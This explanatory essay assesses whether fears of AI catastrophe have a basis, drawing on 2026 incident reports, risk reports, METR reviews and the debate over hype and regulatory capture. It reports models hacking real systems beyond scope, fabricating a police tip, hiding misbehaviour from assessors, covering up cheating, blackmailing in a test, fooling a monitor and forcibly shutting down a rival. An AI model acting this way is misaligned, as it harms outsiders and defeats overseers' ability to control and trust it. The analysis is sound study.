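In September, Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same signs one at a time without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.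 It also regretted relying in July on what the model said it believed.

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a choice it had made in training. It had built two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible rather than forcing a way through. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The danger Whittaker takes seriously and the one she dismisses were hard to separate in this case, because people's decisions had made the model more likely to act against their intentions and then given it the opportunity.

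A faulty connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's first search had found about one such run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many runs in the larger set may never have reached the internet, but the gap between them shows that calling this behaviour simply rare or common would be misleading. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

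On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases, some involving US government websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model ran commands on a university's server, Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee, and several models submitted forms they should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting as a tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police marked the tip as spam, but were angry that they had not heard about it for more than two months. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the company's assessment of "minimal real-world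 impact".

Other companies had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's decision to hold back a flagship product suggests that the problem has some basis in evidence,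 though it is somewhat reassuring that the company found these faults before release.

Nobody has shown that any of these systems was hostile to people. Anthropic found that its models in the four hacking incidents did not pursue any goal beyond the exercise, coordinate with other agents or hide what they did. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of technological doom, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But it also points out that OpenAI's agents communicated secretly in the Hugging Face case and covered up their cheating, so Anthropic's findings do not apply to every company's models.

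If Whittaker meant that no one has seen an AI system hate people or plot against them, she is right. The argument for loss of control requires much less. It starts with a system that keeps pursuing a goal after its makers would want it to stop, which several companies have now seen. There is also some evidence, though less, of systems resisting correction. When Anthropic replayed the incidents with a safeguard switched on, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, whereas Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

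### Could a present system cause a catastrophe?

The fear probably has some scientific basis, according to the people who have looked most closely, though they are not very sure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a second, unreleased model. Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It also thinks the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a fault.

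Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August. The Japanese ITmedia article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* attributes the change to behaviour in tests that deliberately push a model to extremes. In one test, several copies of Claude shared a workspace and competed for resources and good marks, and Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a competitor. The model also hid some of its bad behaviour from the people assessing it.

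METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

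METR's reason for agreeing matters for future models. If today's models were safe because developers had learned to give them the right aims, more capable models made the same way might be safe too. But if they are safe because they are not yet good enough at what a catastrophe would require, every improvement makes them a little less safe.

AI is also improving fast. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was advancing, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated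 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. So METR's main reason for calm is weakening, and it will be hard to tell when that reason no longer holds.

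The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view in February 2026. Its chapter on loss of control describes experts as deeply divided over how likely such an outcome is. It concludes that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without help. The report also raised the concern that models had become better at telling tests from real use, since a model that behaves well only in tests could pass them all. Developers learn less from tests, too, when a model makes the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 later did when it caused real harm while describing the real world as a test.

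If Whittaker was talking about the systems of October 2026, the best available judgement supports her. Most of the people she was disputing would also agree, because their forecasts are about more capable systems, though some of them expect those systems within months.

### Can anyone calculate the odds?

Christiano concedes that there are no similar past events to count, so forecasters have to break an AI takeover into steps, guess how likely each one is and multiply. The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If a catastrophe requires four steps, each depending on the one before, someone who gives every step a 50% chance arrives at about 6%, and someone who gives every step 80% arrives at about 41%. Two sensible people could easily differ by that much on each step.

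This is roughly why two essayists in Breakthrough Journal object to putting a number on the chance of doom. They have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims about the environment, and they acknowledge that they have no special knowledge of AI. They want people to examine how a disaster could actually happen and the assumptions behind any seemingly precise figure. They still see reason to worry, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

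Surveys of experts don't solve the problem. The best-known one is now dated, but it shows how much the wording matters. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though the narrower event can't be likelier than the broader one.

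Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that about 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is far from "no basis", but the sample is small, and someone could agree with the statement while putting the risk at 1% or at 50%. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about them.

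Another approach is to check who has forecast well before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument barely brought the groups closer. When the institute checked their shorter-term predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear relation between how accurate people had been and how much they feared extinction, so the results don't show whom to believe.

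By autumn 2026, the most worried forecasters were talking about timescales of months. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Mother Jones he now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. Even among people who fear such risks, the more common view is that the extreme dangers are a few years away. These quotations come from some of the most alarmed people in a small field, not from a survey. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is also quoted, is married to Christiano. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers because its members may rely on the same information. Cotra thinks the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

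Whittaker would therefore be right to say that no accepted method gives the probability. But this is also a problem for her, because anyone who calls the fear baseless is treating the probability as close to zero, and no accepted method gives that estimate either.

### Is research on scheming bad science?

The strongest scientific criticism of the people who warn about AI comes from inside AI safety research. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its makers don't share, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers were convinced that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, reviewed the video and found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. The trainers had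 badly wanted an ape to use language and had focused too much on the striking moments.

Summerfield and colleagues thought many researchers studying scheming were making the same mistakes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* lists their complaints, which include reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerated interpretations. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that "the science of evaluation is non-existent".

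A well-known experiment by Anthropic is an example of what they had in mind. In 2025 its researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Newspapers reported that AI resorts to blackmail, but most did not make clear that the researchers had been trying to produce this behavior. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that when a model found a harmless alternative, such as emailing the chief executive, the team rewrote the scenario to remove it.

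Lynch said the purpose was to show people what the risk looks like. Other researchers defend such work as a way of finding out what a model might do in the worst circumstances. This defence is fair within limits. A fire laboratory can set light to sofas to learn which ones burn, but to predict how many houses will burn down, someone also has to know how often people drop lit cigarettes on sofas. Similarly, the blackmail study does not show how often a model in ordinary use would find itself with a secret, a threat and no other way out. Summerfield and colleagues were asking for better experiments, and did not claim that scheming was impossible.

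Part of their criticism doesn't apply to the incidents of 2026, because nobody was trying to get Claude to attack a real company, and Anthropic found out only by searching old records. But the incidents are still anecdotes, and they come from exercises in which Claude was told to attack something.

Anthropic's follow-up work had more of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. In one experiment, researchers built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident and tested nine models in it. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked. The ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained on exercises it could win by cheating, attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for cheating on tests can make it behave dangerously elsewhere, which is an early step in the argument for loss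 of control.

Some of the old weaknesses remain. In another simulation, modelled on Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages can't be read as rates in normal use. The models were also right whenever they decided that their surroundings were fake and their actions would hurt nobody. Anthropic makes both points itself. The research is young and often clumsy, but experiments could contradict its claims, so outsiders can criticise it in detail. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has no scientific basis.

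### The case for AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most complete version of a position like Whittaker's. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because people had to reorganise their work around them. They think AI will spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

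Narayanan and Kapoor care less about how intelligent a system is than about how much power people give it. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone let it run something important, and that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would fail in those jobs first. They accept that models sometimes deceive, but see this as an engineering problem. They would rather rely on defences outside the model, such as limits on what it can access, than on making the model trustworthy.

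The evidence from 2026 supports them on that last point. Anthropic tested the filters that come with its public models and found that they would have blocked the three hacking incidents it studied in depth. But another of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the worst one, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that nothing around it was real. Outside defences that use AI can evidently be misled by what the monitored model writes.

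Their argument about gradual trust is weaker, partly because of Whittaker's own examples. It assumes that organisations test a system on small tasks before they rely on it for large ones. In the ship case, the military began preparing to board based on a chatbot's unchecked answer. If people are as careless as Whittaker says, nobody can count on them to discover that a system is misaligned while it is still doing unimportant work. Her evidence of careless use therefore weakens one of the best arguments for dismissing loss of control.

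The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, made a related objection in 2025, pointing out that doctors, lawyers and officials had taken up chatbots within a couple of years, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. Some progress also hardly depends on the rest of society, because a company can use AI to build better AI without persuading hospitals or ministries to change how they work. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that this is already happening.

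Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors in publishing a list of points on which they agreed, in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that if AI able to do everything people can do arrived in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether that will happen soon. The dispute is about timing and how institutions behave, and the leading sceptics do not treat the other side's fear as baseless.

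### Can a superintelligent system make a stupid mistake?

Whittaker's remark that the chatbot behind the ship report cannot count as superintelligent is fair. One error would not quite prove it, though, because even the best human analysts make errors, and a system could outperform them all and still occasionally get a cargo list wrong.

The remark also does not extend to later systems, and even in 2026 the same companies' models produced both gross errors and extraordinary results. On 20 November, five weeks after the Brazilian version of her interview appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Alpöge found the proof with Claude. A computer has checked every step. Four months earlier, another version of Claude sent the Philadelphia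 police a witness statement about a murder it had no information about.

The contrast is understandable because in mathematics a program can reject a wrong step immediately, and the model can try again as many times as it needs. No program can check a claim about what a pump on a Chinese ship is for. Someone who judged AI by only one of these cases would either trust the ship report too much or not have believed the proof possible.

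Mistakes don't necessarily make a capable system harmless. Early in its test, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its booby-trapped software would be unacceptable if the internet it had reached was real. It then dropped this objection, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as proof that everything was staged. A less capable model would not have managed the break-in, and one with better judgement would have stopped. Whittaker's warnings about careless use rest on the same idea, that a system can be both unreliable and dangerous.

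Her example supports a better argument. To escape human control, a system would have to avoid detection for a long time, and one that mistakes today's date for evidence of a conspiracy would probably slip up early enough for people to intervene. Such mistakes may offer real protection for now, but only while systems keep making them and somebody is checking. The companies that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic took until July to find an attack that had begun in April.

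## Do warnings of catastrophe help AI companies and hide present harms?

A warning of catastrophe can help or hurt the business of the company that gives it, whether or not the warning is true. Who gains from such warnings is therefore a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. Whittaker has been asking who gains since the spring of 2023, when Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Altman and hundreds of others signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI".

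### What she has argued since 2023

Whittaker says that warnings of extinction advertise the power of AI products, draw attention away from people AI already harms, and favour the few companies with enough data and computing power to build the largest models. Each claim could be true without the others.

In an interview with futurezone, Whittaker called Hinton's warning implicit advertising because it made AI systems seem more powerful and important. She allowed that some of the people who warn may be sincere, but said they feed the publicity anyway. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI or Google gained more from the attention, she said both benefited. She did not think open-source licences would change much, because only large companies can afford to train the models.

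Her complaint about distraction is partly personal. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said Hinton had not supported colleagues who took risks to raise concerns much earlier. One was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found his remark stunning, because the harms that concern Gebru can be existential for the people who suffer them.

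She took this further in a Slate interview headlined "A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of". In the extracts Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argues that waiting for a danger that threatens even the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

Most of the harms she had in mind were undramatic. She told the news site Context that researchers had been documenting them for years, and pointed to studies of racial bias in facial recognition. In her interview with Davies, she cited an estimate that 100 million people do insecure work behind AI systems, such as labelling data or removing horrifying images, which can damage their mental health.

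Several of her allies make the same argument, including Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. In a 2023 Scientific American article, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged people to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, has also given her a platform for the argument. At one of its events, she said that critics needed to make bolder demands, because "Being right is not a strategy".

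Her language has hardly changed since 2023, when she told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that "Ghost stories are contagious", as OODA Loop reports. The phrase "ghost stories" appears again in El Mostrador's version of the BBC interview. Her examples have changed more, and by July 2025 she was concentrating on AI agents. Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025) reports that she warned a Geneva conference of "a very dangerous juncture". In October 2026 her main examples were the Chinese ship and the school in Minab.

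The ship example fits poorly with the argument Whittaker made in Slate, because a war between the United States and China would threaten the most privileged people in the world along with everyone else, and because such a war, like the catastrophes she dismisses, has not happened. But the example suits her argument about advertising very well, since no company would want to boast about a chatbot that misjudges a ship's cargo.

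### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

If a company says its product might one day overpower humanity, investors may conclude that the product is very valuable. Critics quoted by Columbia Journalism Review accuse industry leaders of exaggerating the threat to sound both all-powerful and responsible.

Gebru made a similar charge in November 2026. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said the companies' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She linked this message to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings and to the defence contracts they want. She also said the companies were using the danger as an excuse not to list, though Anthropic listed two weeks later. If talk of danger can explain both listing and not listing, neither is evidence for the theory that such talk helps the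 companies.

Gebru also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He told her that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. If she remembers correctly, he said this seven years before ChatGPT made such systems a big business, so the fear did not begin as a way to sell them.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings grew, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. But they found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and frightened people. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, but their explanation is still plausible.

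Anthropic's customers apparently did not need to hear about the apocalypse to buy its coding tools in 2026. In March, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) described a public that had moved on from the topic of extinction to using AI for work and children's birthday parties. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew roughly fivefold, to $47 billion. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, cites these figures from Bloomberg in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* and attributes the growth partly to demand for the coding tools.

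Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the distrust had other causes, and that people would do better to criticise companies like his for not yet delivering the benefits they promised. The same warnings could still frighten voters and impress corporate customers, so Baker's complaint doesn't settle whether they help AI companies. But industries don't usually emphasise their own dangers. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played theirs down.

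### What Anthropic's delay says about its motives

A company that gives up money or time because of a danger is more believable than one that only talks about it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

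Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. It adds that the models that bring in money this quarter came out on schedule, and that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The blogger admits that the share rise is weak evidence, because a large stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that track the index had to buy the shares. He also accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because its prospectus had disclosed in October that it had put off training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

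Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose members include *AI 2027*'s lead author, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. That estimate measures the benefit to the world, and Anthropic's loss could be much larger. Rivals are still training their own models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so the delay could shrink the company's lead while barely slowing AI as a whole. The estimate is stronger evidence that one company can do little alone than that the delay was for show.

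OpenAI has also made sacrifices. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

None of this proves that the companies are acting selflessly. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, argues that slowing down after the Hugging Face break-in is good business. His September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), says that a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose the companies to enormous legal claims, and that customers prefer reliable models. If he is right, the delay is weak evidence of altruism, but it is also weak evidence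 for the advertising theory, since a company with good reason to fear its own product doesn't need to invent the danger.

People who follow Anthropic closely tend to think that its leaders mean what they say. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that they "aren't faking it". The same article cites AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that the staff are sincere but finds it hypocritical of them to keep building AI. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

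Many of the people who warn of catastrophe don't work for an AI company. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should build the product the leading companies are racing to build. Whittaker addressed such people in 2023, when she said that sincere believers help the companies' publicity without meaning to. She may be right, but that is a claim about the effect of the warnings, and the evidence that they bring in money is weak.

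### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

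One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in answers would come from the content rather than the style. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

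The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the seriousness of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, and with so many tests a few differences will look real by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had more participants, each answering questions about more harms, the same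 kind of headlines raised the rating by 0.11 points. That is too little to distinguish from zero, so the earlier drop may well have been a fluke.

Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, even right after reading about extinction. This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people stop worrying about other things.

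But it can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or how they affect people who decide how to spend money. Someone filling in a questionnaire can give both dangers nine out of ten, but an editor has one front page, a parliament has limited time, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

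Some evidence suggests that lawmakers can deal with both catastrophic risks and present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models while signing several about deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples are getting old, however, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a different bill on the most advanced models. Whittaker's best example of hype leading to a bad law has little to do with extinction. She told Davies that a clause in Britain's Online Safety Act came partly from a false belief that AI could scan everyone's private messages securely.

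Evidence on funding is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics still received money and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. But nobody knows how much these organisations would have received if fewer donors had been worried about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction may occur. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

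In September 2026, the press covered both warnings of catastrophe and present harms. Coxon's resignation post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The same month, CNN published its story about the Chinese ship, Bloomberg published its investigation of the strike on Minab, and three senators demanded an inquiry into both incidents. But a near-boarding and a missile strike would attract attention in any month, so coverage of them is a poor guide to how much attention low-paid data labelers receive.

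Polls from that autumn show widespread worry about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. This much hostility would be surprising if fear of the future made people relaxed about the present. But the polls don't show how many people worry about their jobs or privacy as well as extinction, so the experiments remain better evidence on that point.

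Whittaker also makes a moral argument in Slate, which no survey can refute. She objects to ranking a possible danger to everyone above actual harm to people with little power. Hinton did rank them that way when he compared his concerns with Gebru's. But someone can put extinction first without ignoring people harmed now, and extinction would kill the poor too. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini thinks fear of doom mostly takes other people's worries about AI one step further, and he would like the two groups to work together instead of fighting.

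### Do the warnings help large companies shape the rules?

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). In his theory, Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that the company can easily follow and its smaller competitors can't.

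The theory makes economic sense, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. In a hypothetical case where an audit costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt start-ups from the rules. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", as The Decoder reported. Amodei said in August 2026 that many of the rules Anthropic favours apply only to companies whose revenue or training spending exceeds a certain level, or only to the most advanced models. Anthropic was the only large AI company to publicly support California's 2025 law, and OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with it". OpenAI would have been more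 enthusiastic if it had seen the law as a way to keep out competitors.

Exemptions don't help a rival that is too big to qualify for them. According to Townhall, the company with the most to lose is Meta, which has released models that anyone can download and run. But Townhall also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year while Anthropic lost money, so Meta can probably afford audits more easily. A rule that required official approval before release would be harder on Meta, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but he points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules.

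Sacks also says that METR, the non-profit Amodei named as a possible outside evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator with personal ties to a company may be lenient with it. But METR was not lenient in its October review of Anthropic's risk report, even though Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

In September Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they demanded their preferred regulation first, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic then delayed its next model without waiting for a law, but kept asking for one. According to Axios, Sacks called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture too.

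He has interests of his own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, which tend to prefer fewer rules. He has been less certain about Anthropic's motives than his posts suggest. In March 2026 he acknowledged that the company might be acting out of ideology, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, its leaders are sincere, though the rules they support could still hurt competitors.

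Whittaker and Gebru, who are far from Sacks politically, also accuse the companies of using fear to gain power, but they expect it to work differently. Sacks fears that warnings will produce too much regulation, whereas Whittaker told Context in 2023 that the industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate it. Critics on her side often add that executives use the warnings to argue for self-regulation. Sacks and Whittaker could both be right about a law that was too strict for small companies and too lenient towards large ones, but few laws would fit both views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

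Companies can also benefit from dismissing the warnings. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculation about its future abilities. His view is close to Whittaker's, and it suited Meta, which was releasing powerful models for anyone to download. The similarity is not evidence that Whittaker is wrong, or that she speaks for Meta, whose WhatsApp is Signal's main rival.

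Her point about concentrated power is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the warnings. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that few companies can do it. Amodei agrees with her on this. He wrote in August that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, and that open models only partly solve the problem because they also need computing power to train and run.

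## What would reduce careless use of AI?

People who use AI carelessly give it more access or authority than their checks can support, so they can either limit what they give it or check it more. Whittaker has spoken mostly about limiting it. Her main subject in 2025 and 2026 has been AI agents, and she has made fairly precise demands of the companies that make them. She has said less about how to prevent military failures like the ones she described to the BBC, though a paper she co-wrote in 2024 deals with the same kind of intelligence work.

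### How an agent gets around encryption

Whittaker's clearest example was her reply to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. He predicted that people would be able to leave all their Christmas shopping to Microsoft's Copilot, which would follow the family group chat to find out who wanted what. According to The Next Web, she replied that Copilot would need her credit card, calendar, Signal messages and home address, and the ability to write to her siblings in her name.

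Suppose her brother writes in the family's Signal group that he would like a certain coat. Encryption protects the message on its way to her phone, but Signal must then decrypt it so that she can read it. The phone's operating system handles the decrypted text too. It displays the text on the screen, may show it in a notification, and allows some programs to take screenshots or read the screen aloud. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that an agent with permission to use one of these functions can copy the message without the encryption key. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the text then goes there. Her brother never installed the agent and may not know it exists.

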